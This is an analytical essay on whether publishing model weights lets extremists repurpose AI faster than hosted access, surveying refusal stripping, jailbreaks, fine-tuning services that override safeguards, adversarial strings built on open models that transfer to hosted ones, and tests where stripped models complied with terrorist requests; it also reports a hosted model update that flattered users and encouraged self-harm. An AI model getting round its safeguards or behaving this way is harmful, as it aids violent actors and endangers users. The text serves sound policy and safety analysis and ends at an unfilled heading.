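# Do Released Model Weights Let Extremists Repurpose AI Faster Than Hosted Access Does?

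## Weights, hosted access and what counts as faster repurposing

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists mostly of a long list of numbers called weights. The weights set how strongly each of the model's small processing units acts on the next, and so determine what the model produces for a given input. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model through an app or a programming interface (API). This is called hosted access. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight.

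Extremists, meaning people who promote or plan violence for an ideological cause, can try to repurpose both models with released weights and models offered only through hosted access. Repurposing a model means altering it or getting round its safeguards to use it for something its developer forbids. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether released weights let extremists do this faster, and they often mean different things by "faster".

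### What a holder of the weights can do

Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). The first stage alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The weights store the result of that training and can be copied like any other file, so anyone with a copy needs neither the training data nor the chips. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, therefore treat access to weights as the key to repurposing a model. They put little trust in licences, citing the alleged military use in China of models that Meta had released on terms forbidding it.

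Someone who has a model's weights can run the model on a private machine or a rented server, and nobody else needs to see what they ask it. They can also change the weights and pass the changed version on. Developers sometimes ship an open-weight model with separate software that blocks harmful requests or answers, but anyone running the model themselves can leave that software off.

Hardware is the main limit. Small models run on a good personal computer, while the largest need substantial computing power and people who know how to manage it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the risk of misuse of the largest released models therefore comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes weights.

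A user of a hosted model can send requests, reword the ones the model refuses, and open a new account if the provider closes the old one. He cannot change the weights or switch off the provider's filters, and the provider can record what he types. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes the protections as layers: training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring afterwards. The provider can also repair a safeguard that fails, or withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) counts these options as permanently lost once a developer publishes the weights.

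### Refusals and how people get past them

The first stage of training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to follow or refuse instructions. The developer then trains it further to behave as an assistant. This includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a chosen, usually small, set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes. Refusal training is a kind of fine-tuning, which helps explain why more fine-tuning can undo it. This can happen by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's refusals.

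A stripped model is an open-weight model whose refusals someone has deliberately removed. Its users usually call it "uncensored" or "abliterated". Stripping makes the model give answers it could already have produced, but it adds no knowledge, so a model that knows little chemistry will still answer chemistry questions poorly.

A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets a model to answer what it was trained to refuse. It does not change the weights, and it can work on both hosted and downloaded models. A provider that notices a jailbreak can try to block it. Someone with a downloaded model has less need of jailbreaks, because they can use a version with the refusal training removed.

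### Four routes to a model

A leak is the spread of weights without the developer's consent. In 2023, for example, copies of Meta's LLaMA model spread beyond the researchers Meta had approved. Weights could also be stolen from a company's servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but it rates the danger as high because closed models are on average more capable than open ones. A leaked model may also lack precautions the developer would have taken before publishing it. Stolen weights would matter to extremists only if the thief passed them on.

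In a deliberate release, the developer chooses the timing, so it can first test what happens when someone removes the model's safeguards, or filter dangerous material out of the training data. It can also release in stages. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then opened hosted access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A public release usually also includes documentation and convenient downloads, which save time for all users, including those the developer doesn't want.

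Ordinary hosted access lets the user send requests and read answers, and nothing more.

Some providers also offer a fine-tuning service. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a separate version of the model on them, and the customer uses that version on the provider's servers. The customer can therefore alter the model's behaviour without holding the weights, which complicates the contrast between open and closed models. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that customers can use these services to override the safeguards of hosted models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that several of the model-tampering experiments they cite used fine-tuning services. The provider can still inspect the uploaded examples, monitor how the customer uses the altered version, and delete it.

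### What extremists might want from a model

Jonathan Hall, the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation until November 2026, divided the possible harms into seven categories in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025): faster production of propaganda, new kinds of propaganda, radicalisation by chatbot, help with attacks, new methods of attack, evasion of content moderation, and gradual damage to public debate from disinformation. Three broader groups are enough to compare released weights with hosted access, because they differ in what they require of a model.

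**Propaganda and ideological chatbots.** This group includes translation, artwork, disinformation, text altered to evade a platform's filters, and chatbots that argue for a cause. Most of these uses require fluency more than expertise. Hall expects propagandists to rely mainly on standard tools, and a translation request may contain little that would make a hosted model refuse. Someone building a chatbot with a fixed extremist outlook, however, may want to alter the model itself.

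**Planning and support for conventional attacks.** This group includes research on possible targets, advice on avoiding surveillance, and explanations of existing instructional material. Accuracy and secrecy matter more here. Hall thought that would-be attackers might avoid online models for fear of being observed, at least until offline models became readily available. He classes help with cyberattacks as a new method of attack, but it fits better in this group because most cyberattacks do not kill on a large scale.

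**Mass-casualty weapons**, chiefly biological and chemical ones, require the most from both the model and its user, who would also need technical skill, equipment and a laboratory. A model weak in science is of little use here, even if it never refuses a request.

### Where the time goes

The time needed to repurpose a model has four parts:

total time = getting access + altering the model or getting round its safeguards + running it + obtaining something useful

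Opening an account with a hosted service usually takes minutes. Downloading a released model takes longer, but the larger delay may be the earlier wait for someone to release a model that is good enough for the extremist's purpose. That wait counts if time is measured from when any developer first offers a given ability, but not if it is measured from when a particular person starts work with whatever is available at that point. Writers on the subject do not always make clear which starting point they mean.

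A shared file makes the most difference in the second part, dealing with safeguards. Tse and colleagues separate ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. They stress that one group's work can serve another. A capable team can remove a model's safeguards and post the result, and ordinary users can download it without altering anything, even if the removal took the team three weeks. People share jailbreaks as well, but a provider may block a jailbreak once it circulates, and later users then have to find another. Hall judged getting round the guardrails of the main models "possible but time-consuming".

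With hosted access, the provider runs the model. Someone who has the weights must find or rent suitable hardware and get the software working.

The last part ends when the user has something that serves the purpose, which is still far from carrying out an attack. A weaker model may need many attempts, and a user without expertise may not notice that an answer is wrong. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the help a model gives beyond what the same person could have got without it. A quick answer that only repeats what is in a library book provides no uplift.

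Released weights can be faster for some parts of repurposing and hosted access for others. In a hypothetical case, a small group wants to translate a recruitment leaflet into several languages without softening its tone. It can use a hosted model with safeguards against such content, or a model with its safeguards removed that somebody else has already posted.

| Stage (invented figures, in days) | Hosted model | Stripped open-weight model |
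|---|---:|---:|
| Getting access | under 0.1 | 1 |
| Altering it or getting round safeguards | 3 | 0 |
| Running it | 0 | 6 |
| Obtaining something useful | 1 | 2 |
| Total for the first leaflet | about 4 | 9 |

The stripped model saves three days on safeguards, but its hardware and weaker writing add more than that. Suppose the group makes more leaflets, and the provider closes its account and blocks its workaround each time. Each hosted leaflet then takes four days, while the stripped model is already running and needs only two for each further leaflet. The hosted route is still faster after three leaflets, at 12 days against 13, but slower after four, at 16 against 15.

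Small changes in the assumptions reverse the result. If the user rents a server that takes one day to set up, the two routes produce the first leaflet equally fast. If the hosted model doesn't refuse to translate, it finishes in a day. Any claim that one route is faster therefore needs to specify the goal, the user's skill and equipment, and whether the user wants one output or many.

### Speed, severity and permanence

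Arguments about open weights often conflate three claims: that released weights let extremists reach a given result faster than hosted access does, that they allow worse things, and that nobody can recall them once they are public. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

The faster route to misuse can be the less dangerous one. A small model stripped of its safeguards may produce hateful text within minutes but be useless for anything technical, while a leading hosted model may take weeks to jailbreak and then give more dangerous help. Severity depends on how capable the model is and how much difference removing its safeguards makes. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capabilities between models with and without safeguards widens as models grow. Severity also depends on what was available before the release. Risk assessors use the term marginal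 risk for the danger a release adds beyond that from existing tools and sources.

The clearest evidence on permanence comes from two cases that Casper and colleagues compare. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, but it could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. A developer can still stop offering a model's weights for download, which can slow their spread, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal from the main download sites as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, though not to motivated ones.

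Released weights remain available permanently, so repurposing them becomes easier for later users as hardware gets cheaper and other people learn to remove the safeguards. This does not show that anyone used a released model sooner. Permanence matters most when a danger is discovered after release. If evaluators found that a hosted model gave real help with a biological weapon, the provider could withdraw it that day. The developer of an open-weight model could ask download sites to remove their copies, but would otherwise depend on defences elsewhere, such as the checks that DNA suppliers run on their orders.

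## The case that released weights speed up extremist use

A week after Meta announced its LLaMA model in 2023, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board with a far-right following. Users there were soon sharing guides and showing off antisemitic chatbots. Three months after the leak, Daniel Siegel, then a master's student at Columbia University, drew a warning from the episode in *'RedPilled AI'* (Siegel, 2023). He was writing for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, which publishes analyses of how extremists use technology.

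According to Siegel, the people who altered the model were "presumably" amateur hackers working together without central direction, and they learned to change it substantially within two weeks of the leak. He inferred that people could adapt future models just as quickly if they obtained them unlawfully. On this reasoning, the amateurs already had enough skill and organisation and lacked only access to the model. Later groups would also start with the guides that earlier ones had written.

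Siegel hedged his claims because his evidence was thin. He relied largely on screenshots from anonymous users and did not know what they had done to the model. LLaMA was a base model with no refusal training, so an antisemitic reply doesn't prove that anyone had changed the weights. The same users also made some of their offensive characters with Character.AI, a hosted service. A model needs little capability to act as a bigoted chatbot, so what users did in those two weeks doesn't show how long it would take to get technical help with an attack.

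Siegel was writing about leaked weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) predicted frequent leaks, because weights usually fit in files under 256 gigabytes that people can pass on without a trace. But developers now publish capable models themselves, so extremists no longer have to wait for a leak.

### Why a stripped model might suit terrorists

Adam Hadley runs Tech Against Terrorism, a UK-based non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online. In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026) distinguishes a model's capability, which limits the help a terrorist could get, from its safeguards, which determine how much of that help the model gives. He thinks people can probably remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, and cites research in which less than $200 of computing cut the refusal rate of a model with 70 billion weights to about 1%.

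In *CTC Sentinel*, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, Hadley calls a stripped model on private hardware "close to an ideal terrorist technology". Sceptics had pointed out in the same journal that terrorists historically prefer technology that is accessible, cheap, simple to use and easy to adapt, and concluded that AI would change less than people fear. Hadley accepts nearly all of this but thinks a stripped model fits the description. It is also hard to detect. The user has no account, nobody logs or filters the conversation, and no provider can cut off access.

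A hosted chatbot also meets several of these criteria, some of them better. It is often free, works on any phone, and needs no setup. Hadley's argument about released weights therefore depends mostly on the user being able to change the model freely, use it unobserved, and keep it permanently, which hosted models don't allow.

Using a model that no one monitors could save extremists time as well as reduce their risk of arrest. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Clara Broekaert and Colin Clarke cite the political scientist Jacob Shapiro's point that time terrorists spend staying hidden is time they can't spend planning. Broekaert and Clarke think private chatbots could ease that trade-off if Islamic State supporters find ones that work well enough. In messages the two researchers had collected by April 2026, one supporter recommended locally run models because no company would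 receive his questions and report him to the authorities.

Hadley worries most about people who radicalise themselves online. He expects them to gain more from a long exchange, in which the model treats the project as serious and helps a little at a time, than from a single dangerous answer. One person NPR (2026) interviewed about stripped models was disturbed by how cheerfully some of them responded to the idea of building a bomb, and imagined the effect on someone with no other company. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot test, two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of the harmful requests. The organisation has since tested more than 130 models, and three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

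A provider can also withdraw a hosted model from everyone at once. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, recounts how Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026 and took it offline within days, after the US government demanded that the company stop serving foreign nationals. Hadley uses the same case to show that governments have leverage over hosted models but not over published weights. The example also partly weakens his side's case, because someone had jailbroken Fable 5 within two days of launch.

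Hadley's description fits the largest released models poorly. He acknowledges that nobody can run a model with 2.8 trillion weights on home hardware, but he calls this a logistical problem that would disappear once somebody offered a stripped version online from a permissive country. But anyone using that service would again be sending questions to a stranger's server, and the operator could log the questions or shut the service down. For now, a user who wants complete privacy has to accept a smaller model.

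### One person alters the model and many download it

Only one skilled person or team has to remove a model's safeguards, as Tse and colleagues pointed out. This is a response to the obvious objection to Siegel and Hadley that most extremists are not programmers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and locates the concern among highly motivated malicious actors. But if an expert spends 60 hours stripping a model and 15,000 people download the result, the labour comes to about 14 seconds per download, and the downloaders do none of it. The expert need not be an extremist or know that extremists use the result.

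10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes this division of labour. A search of the main public site for sharing models found 3,471 original stripped models published between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 for each original. Compression shrinks a model so that it runs on an ordinary computer, usually with some loss of quality. Most of the people making copies did not strip models themselves. Of at least 1,055 accounts that published originals, only 24% also redistributed compressed versions. Others made roughly 1,800 copies of one account's 192 originals.

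Stripping has also become easier. Until November 2025 it required a working knowledge of a model's internals. Then a developer published a tool that automates it, and the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. Users can sometimes skip the installation too. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that use or recommend stripped models, and 110 of them mention the messaging app Telegram, where people can message such a model like any other contact. People who use a model this way give up some privacy, as they would with Hadley's imagined online service.

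10a Labs expects little from takedowns aimed at the people who strip safeguards from models, because other people's copies remain after a site deletes the original. Copying is more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the compressed copies, so action against a few redistributors would affect much more of the supply.

These figures are rough measures of supply. 10a Labs counted postings, not distinct models, and relied on an AI classifier whose accuracy it did not check. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) gives a better idea of demand. It identified 11,598 uncensored models on the same site, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. That implies about 179 million downloads, but about 20 million were of a single model from the French company Mistral, an ordinary base model from which nobody had to remove safeguards. The total also includes repeat and automated downloads,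 and neither study shows how many of the users were extremists.

Removing refusals suits this division of labour because almost everyone who wants a stripped model wants the same thing. To make a chatbot that argues for one particular movement, however, someone has to collect suitable texts and train the model on them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* says that fine-tuning takes about the knowledge taught in a graduate machine learning course, and that practical experience would help. A movement would need at least one person with that knowledge, though one may be enough.

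Uri Klempner, who works for the AI safety company Alice, doubts that even a ready supply removes the obstacle. He describes a pattern in which roughly half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort doubles, and he thinks moving to an open model could double the effort. But his estimate includes the time needed to learn how to get past the model's safeguards, and someone who downloads a copy without them can skip that step. Finding a suitable model and getting it to run would still put some people off.

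Released weights may also speed up the misuse of hosted models. Researchers have used open-weight models to generate strings of characters that make those models comply with harmful requests, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* reports that the same strings worked on hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. An attacker can test such strings on a downloaded model as often as he likes without a provider noticing. This supports the case against release, but it also makes it harder to compare the speed of released and hosted access, because released weights then account for some of the speed of hosted misuse.

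### Small groups with modest models

*AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (Fishman, 2026) responds to another objection, that freely available models are weaker than the best hosted ones. Brian Fishman, who once led Facebook's work against terrorist and hate groups, argues in this article for the national security website War on the Rocks that terrorists often don't need the best models. An army hesitates to use an autonomous weapon that might pick the wrong target, because the mistake wastes expensive equipment and has political and moral consequences. Many terrorist groups attack civilians anyway and can tolerate much cruder targeting. A model too unreliable for an army may therefore be good enough for them, and they can start using it earlier.

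Fishman is thinking more of small autonomous drones than of chatbots. For drones, running a model locally matters because it removes the need for a connection to a provider's server. Safeguards matter little here, because telling one kind of vehicle from another involves no harmful request that a model could refuse. Released weights save time in this case by letting a group put the model on the drone itself.

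Fishman expects such attacks within the next few years, but doesn't describe terrorists as especially quick. In 2007, he and his colleagues at West Point wondered why al-Qaeda was so slow to take up social media, which it adopted about three years later. He concludes that a delay is no reason to expect that extremists won't start using a technology. The delay does suggest that a tool's availability is a poor guide to when they will use it. Fishman discloses a commercial interest as co-founder of a company that sells safety services to AI developers.

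Broekaert and Clarke agree with Fishman that weaker models are good enough for many purposes, but they expect smaller consequences. They think AI makes the more likely uses, such as propaganda and operational planning, only moderately more severe, though small gains in efficiency could add up. The Islamic State supporters they observed were mostly discussing ideas for attacks, and few showed they could carry them out.

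### The argument as premises and a conclusion

None of these writers sets out the whole argument. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Anyone with suitable hardware can alter and run a model whose weights are public, and the developer cannot recall it. *(Empirical)*
2. Skilled people strip such models soon after release and at low cost. *(Empirical)*
3. They share the results, and people without their skills can obtain and run them. *(Empirical)*
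4. The stripped models are good enough for at least some of the things extremists want to do. *(Empirical; the answer differs between propaganda, conventional attacks and mass-casualty weapons)*
5. For those purposes, getting round a hosted model's safeguards and bans takes longer than finding a stripped model, setting it up and putting up with its weaker answers. *(Empirical)*
6. One route is faster than another if an extremist starting today would get something useful from it sooner. *(A definition)*

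**Conclusion:** For those purposes, released weights let extremists repurpose AI faster than hosted access does.

Only premise 5 compares released weights with hosted access, and it has the least support in these writings. Siegel timed one leaked model but had no hosted model to compare it with. Hadley shows that stripped models comply far more readily, but he did not measure how long a determined user would need to get the same help from a hosted one. The missing comparison is much less of a problem for Fishman's drones, where a hosted model would be a poor substitute.

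The conclusion is about what released weights make possible. The claim that they actually speed extremists up also requires that extremists choose models stripped of safeguards over the hosted chatbots they already know. Hadley's list of the properties terrorists look for is a reason to expect this choice, but not evidence that they have made it.

### What its holders do not claim

Hadley says he is not arguing against open models, which he counts among the most valuable developments in the field because they let organisations keep data private and let countries without a leading laboratory run capable systems under their own laws. He wants developers to try to strip the safeguards from their own models before release and publish the results. If the safeguards come off easily and the model is highly capable, he thinks a controlled release, or none, may be the right response. He also found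 that hosted models' protection against terrorist misuse was shallow and uneven.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel take a similar position in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* They note that hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss with the safeguards removed appeared after its release, and that altering a model takes little expertise or money. They propose shared standards, with stricter conditions for more capable models. They fear that one serious case of misuse could turn the public against openness altogether.

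Fishman wants governments to restrict the use of models but not their training. He wants the US Congress to make clear that deliberately fine-tuning a model to facilitate violence is evidence of premeditation, without increasing the liability of the companies that developed the underlying model. He also asks companies that host open models to watch for abuse, though he accepts that this won't stop terrorists who run models on their own machines.

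## The case that release changes little

Skeptics usually accept that someone can remove a released model's safeguards within days and share the result, but they doubt that this changes what extremists can do or how soon they can do it. They make three independent arguments: models repeat what people can already find, hosted models already help extremists, and terrorists adopt new technology slowly.

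### Extremists can already find the information

The developer of a tool for removing refusals from AI models compared AI to a search engine in a May 2026 NPR interview, which appears in Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. He argued that a model processes and retrieves information, and that criminals use it for the same reason they use other tools. He also objected to a handful of companies deciding what everyone's models may discuss, and feared that restrictions would leave only the powerful with unrestricted models.

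Most of the information in a model stripped of its safeguards came from already published text. Someone who could find a manual in two hours of searching saves at most two hours by asking the model for the same content.

The argument is stronger still if a lack of information never held attackers back. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian come close to saying this in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published in July 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They accept that AI can help attackers choose targets, plan journeys and design bombs. But much of this information is already online, and they think the main change is that a model organises it faster and tailors it to the user. Many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience or poor logistics, which a model can't eliminate. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for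 more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade.

Broekaert and Clarke use Islamic State's vehicle bombs to show how much depends on practice. The group became skilled at building them through years of trial and error, but their quality fell towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the group's engineers had died.

Propagandists already have plenty of material but lack an audience. The sceptics Hadley answers in *CTC Sentinel* point out that when anyone can produce endless text and images, terrorists, like everyone else, find it harder to get attention. People also resist persuasion and filter what they read through existing beliefs and friendships. Byman and Subrahmanian add that most propaganda fails, and that terrorist groups lack the expertise to evade the systems large platforms use to find it.

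The comparison with a search engine leaves out privacy. A search engine is a hosted service whose operator can log what people type, so someone afraid of surveillance may gain from a local model even if its answers are no better than the search engine's. Search results also don't answer follow-up questions or give the continuing encouragement that worries Hadley. Hadley's organisation found that some models' answers went beyond what a web search returned.

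The argument also gives better support to the claim that models add little danger than to the claim that they save no time. A model that organises public information faster does save the user time, though perhaps not much. A hosted model can do the same, so released weights save additional time only where the hosted model refuses or the user is afraid to ask it.

### Hosted models already help extremists

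*Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (Allen, 2025) lists five plots and attacks from 2025, in Singapore, Israel, Finland and the United States, in which the people involved used AI platforms to plan or to get help with explosives. In another case, police in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State sympathiser in April 2025 and found violent fantasies and questions about explosives in his ChatGPT logs, but no imminent plot. According to CSIS, Indian investigators reportedly allege that the main suspect in a Delhi bombing that November learned from YouTube and ChatGPT.

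Islamic State's media outlets have mostly discussed hosted services too. Broekaert and Clarke found a guide to using ChatGPT safely that an unofficial outlet supporting the group published in August 2023. In June 2025 the magazine of its Afghan branch reviewed several chatbots, most of them hosted, and cautiously recommended one whose provider says it collects no personal data.

If hosted models already give extremists what they want, keeping weights closed would mainly send them back to those models. Suppose 100 extremists would have used a released model with its safeguards removed, and 90 of them could get the same help from a hosted model with slightly more effort. Keeping the weights closed would then deny that help to only ten. Release also can't save much time for a plotter who already gets a useful answer from a hosted chatbot in minutes.

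A ban might not keep the weights out of reach. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says that weights spread worldwide within minutes of publication, so an American ban would stop only legitimate American users. The article likens this argument to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. It acknowledges that fine-tuning can remove safeguards from closed models too, but doesn't accept this as a reason to leave safeguards out. Peng's argument is strongest for weights already in circulation and for foreign developers whom American law doesn't bind, and it doesn't apply to models that are never published.

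Hadley gives the sceptics some support, even though he worries about models stripped of their safeguards. In his pilot test, the open-weight model Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, ranked among the safest, alongside Anthropic's hosted Claude. He concluded that the important division was not between open and closed models. But only four of the 27 models were closed, and Falcon3 was tested with its safeguards intact.

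The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that redirecting misuse achieves little. Someone who switches from a private model to a hosted one is using a service that can record what he asks, and investigators in Vienna had chat logs to read. Such records help only if somebody acts on them, and Broekaert and Clarke say OpenAI failed to act appropriately on chat logs it had flagged before the 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

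Known cases may also exaggerate how much extremists rely on hosted models, because a plotter who runs a model privately leaves no record with a provider. Broekaert and Clarke warn that the small number of documented plots reflects how little outsiders can see. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, disputes that hackers could easily use closed models in place of open ones. He expects attackers to avoid relying heavily on closed models, because dedicated teams would monitor and block them, and thinks they can make open models more useful by removing safeguards and training them further. He still wants American companies to release more open weights, partly because he thinks defenders can gain more from AI than attackers.

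### Terrorists take up technology slowly

The sceptics in *CTC Sentinel* (May 2026) start from affordances, the things a tool allows a particular user to do, whatever its maker intended. They condense two existing lists of what makes technology attractive to terrorists into three properties: what the technology can do, how easily terrorists can obtain and use it, and what effect it has.

Language models are widely available, though not everywhere. Only 13% of people in Chad, a country facing a severe terrorist threat, were online in 2025. The sceptics see clear gains in efficiency for propaganda and research on targets, but much less evidence that chatbots radicalise people or enable new methods of attack. They also doubt that the effect will be large. Jihadist movements, for example, prize religious authority and may lose credibility with their own supporters if they rely on a machine.

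The sceptics accept that terrorists took up newspapers, television and social media early, because terrorism is partly a form of communication. For attacks, though, terrorists tend to use what is cheap and readily available. In 2009 President Obama warned of terrorist attacks launched by "a few key strokes". Since then terrorists have made heavy use of knives and vehicles, while researchers have yet to attribute any destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation with confidence. The sceptics also think exaggerated fears do harm, and point to the part that fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction played in the case for invading Iraq.

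Islamic State's use of AI fits this picture. According to Broekaert and Clarke, supporters began making propaganda images with AI in about 2023. After the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, one supporter circulated a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter. Others debated whether believers were allowed to use such tools at all, and later videos blurred the presenter's face, apparently to respect a prohibition on depicting living beings. In June 2025 the Afghan branch's magazine declared the use of AI a personal religious duty, then retracted the claim. The magazine's practical advice was shallow. It suggested, for example, asking a chatbot for ideas for a modest fashion business.

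Broekaert and Clarke conclude that supporters have used AI mainly to remove small obstacles, such as slow translation and complicated manuals. CSIS expects this pattern to continue. Terrorist groups are often cautious because a failed experiment can waste scarce money or expose the network. They usually wait until a technology is commercially available or others have shown that it works. Byman and Subrahmanian therefore expect change to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with less skilled attackers becoming modestly more competent.

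A slow start doesn't guarantee slow progress later. Broekaert and Clarke write that violent groups adopt technology in four phases: clumsy experiments, repeated improvement, a breakthrough with a sharp rise in effective use, and finally a contest with the authorities. The present failures could be the first of these phases. Violent groups also seem to be moving beyond propaganda, since former members of Boko Haram have told a researcher that the group used AI to plan attacks.

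The evidence of caution also comes mostly from organisations, not from the self-radicalised individuals who worry Hadley most. A teenager who already uses a chatbot for homework doesn't need a ruling from a magazine before asking it about something else.

Even if extremists continue to adopt AI slowly, that delays their use of hosted and released models alike. It is a reason to expect less harm from both, but it doesn't show which they could repurpose sooner.

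### Where the sceptics worry about released models

Broekaert and Clarke call extremists' use of locally run models one of the most worrying and least studied parts of the subject. Like Hadley, they worry that users can remove the safeguards and plan attacks unobserved. In the Islamic State chat server they studied, one user said he had generated code with a locally run model and called the result flawless. They also cite analysts who suspect that al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel uses open-source models to help modify drones, but they say this needs more evidence.

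CSIS points to the number of models available. In May 2026 the main public site for sharing models offered 368,944 that generate text, and Byman and Subrahmanian think a mediocre programmer could turn one into an extremist chatbot. That figure includes many models with their safeguards intact and many too weak to be useful. Allen calls purpose-built terrorist chatbots "more a spectre than a reality", but lists open models and easier customisation among the conditions that could make them real.

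The *CTC Sentinel* sceptics don't compare released weights with hosted access, but they suggest that fear of surveillance may be one reason terrorists have made limited use of AI. A private model removes much of the risk of surveillance, which is partly why Hadley thinks the sceptics' criteria count against their view.

### A middle position: it depends on the purpose and the lag

Some writers think the answer depends on what the extremist wants to do and on the capability lag, which is how long the best released models take to match the best hosted ones. The lag hardly matters to someone translating slogans, because older released models can already do that. It matters a great deal if only the newest hosted models can help with a biological weapon, because the extremist must then get past the hosted model's safeguards or wait for a released model to catch up. If the wait is six months and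 a jailbreak takes two months, the hosted route is faster.

Scott Alexander takes a neutral position in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published in August 2026. He puts the lag at about six months and expects it to last. He thinks criminals will use released models for hacking, possibly causing billions of dollars in damage, and that governments will then restrict the models. He is more worried about biological attacks, but notes that most attempts by non-state groups have killed nobody. AI would make such attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so he expects a small attack to prompt action before a huge one happens.

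Alexander recognises that the small attack might never come, because attempts are rare and AI improves quickly. Another problem with his plan is that a ban introduced after an attack could prevent further releases but not recall the model the attacker had used.

OpenAI released gpt-oss after judging that it wasn't "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. Özcan and colleagues, who would rather set conditions before release, call comparing a new model only with existing ones a moving target, since every release can raise the level of danger against which developers judge the next. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba had released models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. Tech Against Terrorism (2026) wants controls on the distribution of models as well as on their evaluation.

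Hosted models' lead over released models matters less to groups that adopt tools slowly. If a terrorist group takes three years to adopt a tool, released models will have closed a six-month gap long before then. The lead matters more to individuals who try each new model as soon as it appears.

### The factual disagreements

Much of the dispute comes down to a few factual questions:

- **How much does a model add to public sources?** The developer NPR interviewed sees a retrieval tool, CSIS expects modest gains for inexperienced attackers, and Hadley thinks small amounts of help add up over a long conversation.
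- **Could people who lost access to stripped models get the same help from hosted ones?** The case for redirection assumes that most could, at little cost in time. Saxe thinks monitoring would put off serious attackers, at least in hacking.
- **Which models do extremists use?** Many known cases involve hosted chatbots, but those are also the cases in which a provider is likely to have records.
- **How large is the lag, and is it growing?** Saxe puts it at a few months, Astral Codex Ten at about six, and Michigan Public at less than a year, citing the *International AI Safety Report*. danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, thinks the gap is probably widening, but is comparing released models with the leading companies' internal ones, which extremists can't normally use either.
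- **Will terrorists remain slow to adopt AI?** The *CTC Sentinel* sceptics rely on a long record of simple methods, while Broekaert and Clarke think early failures can precede a sharp rise.
- **Which attacks matter most?** An opinion article, Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), warns that fear of engineered plagues and nuclear bombs distracts from likelier kinds of attack. But according to Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, leading developers and government AI institutes now consider a major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI a credible concern.

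## How quickly altered versions have appeared

Both sides accept that people alter released models quickly, but few writers give dates. The cases with usable dates run from June 2022 to August 2026. The slowest took about three months. In the fastest, a copy with its safeguards removed reportedly appeared the day after release, though much of the gap between cases comes from differences in what was counted.

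*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic analysis of what developers gain by holding weights back, recommends recording four dates for each model: its announcement, the opening of hosted access, the publication of the weights, and the day a given kind of user has it working. The gaps between these dates vary. OpenAI waited 264 days after announcing GPT-2 to publish the model's largest version. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, 11 days after opening hosted access.

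The count for altered versions should start on the day the weights get out. However, anyone with a Moonshot account could try to jailbreak K3 starting 11 days before the public could download it.

### GPT-4chan

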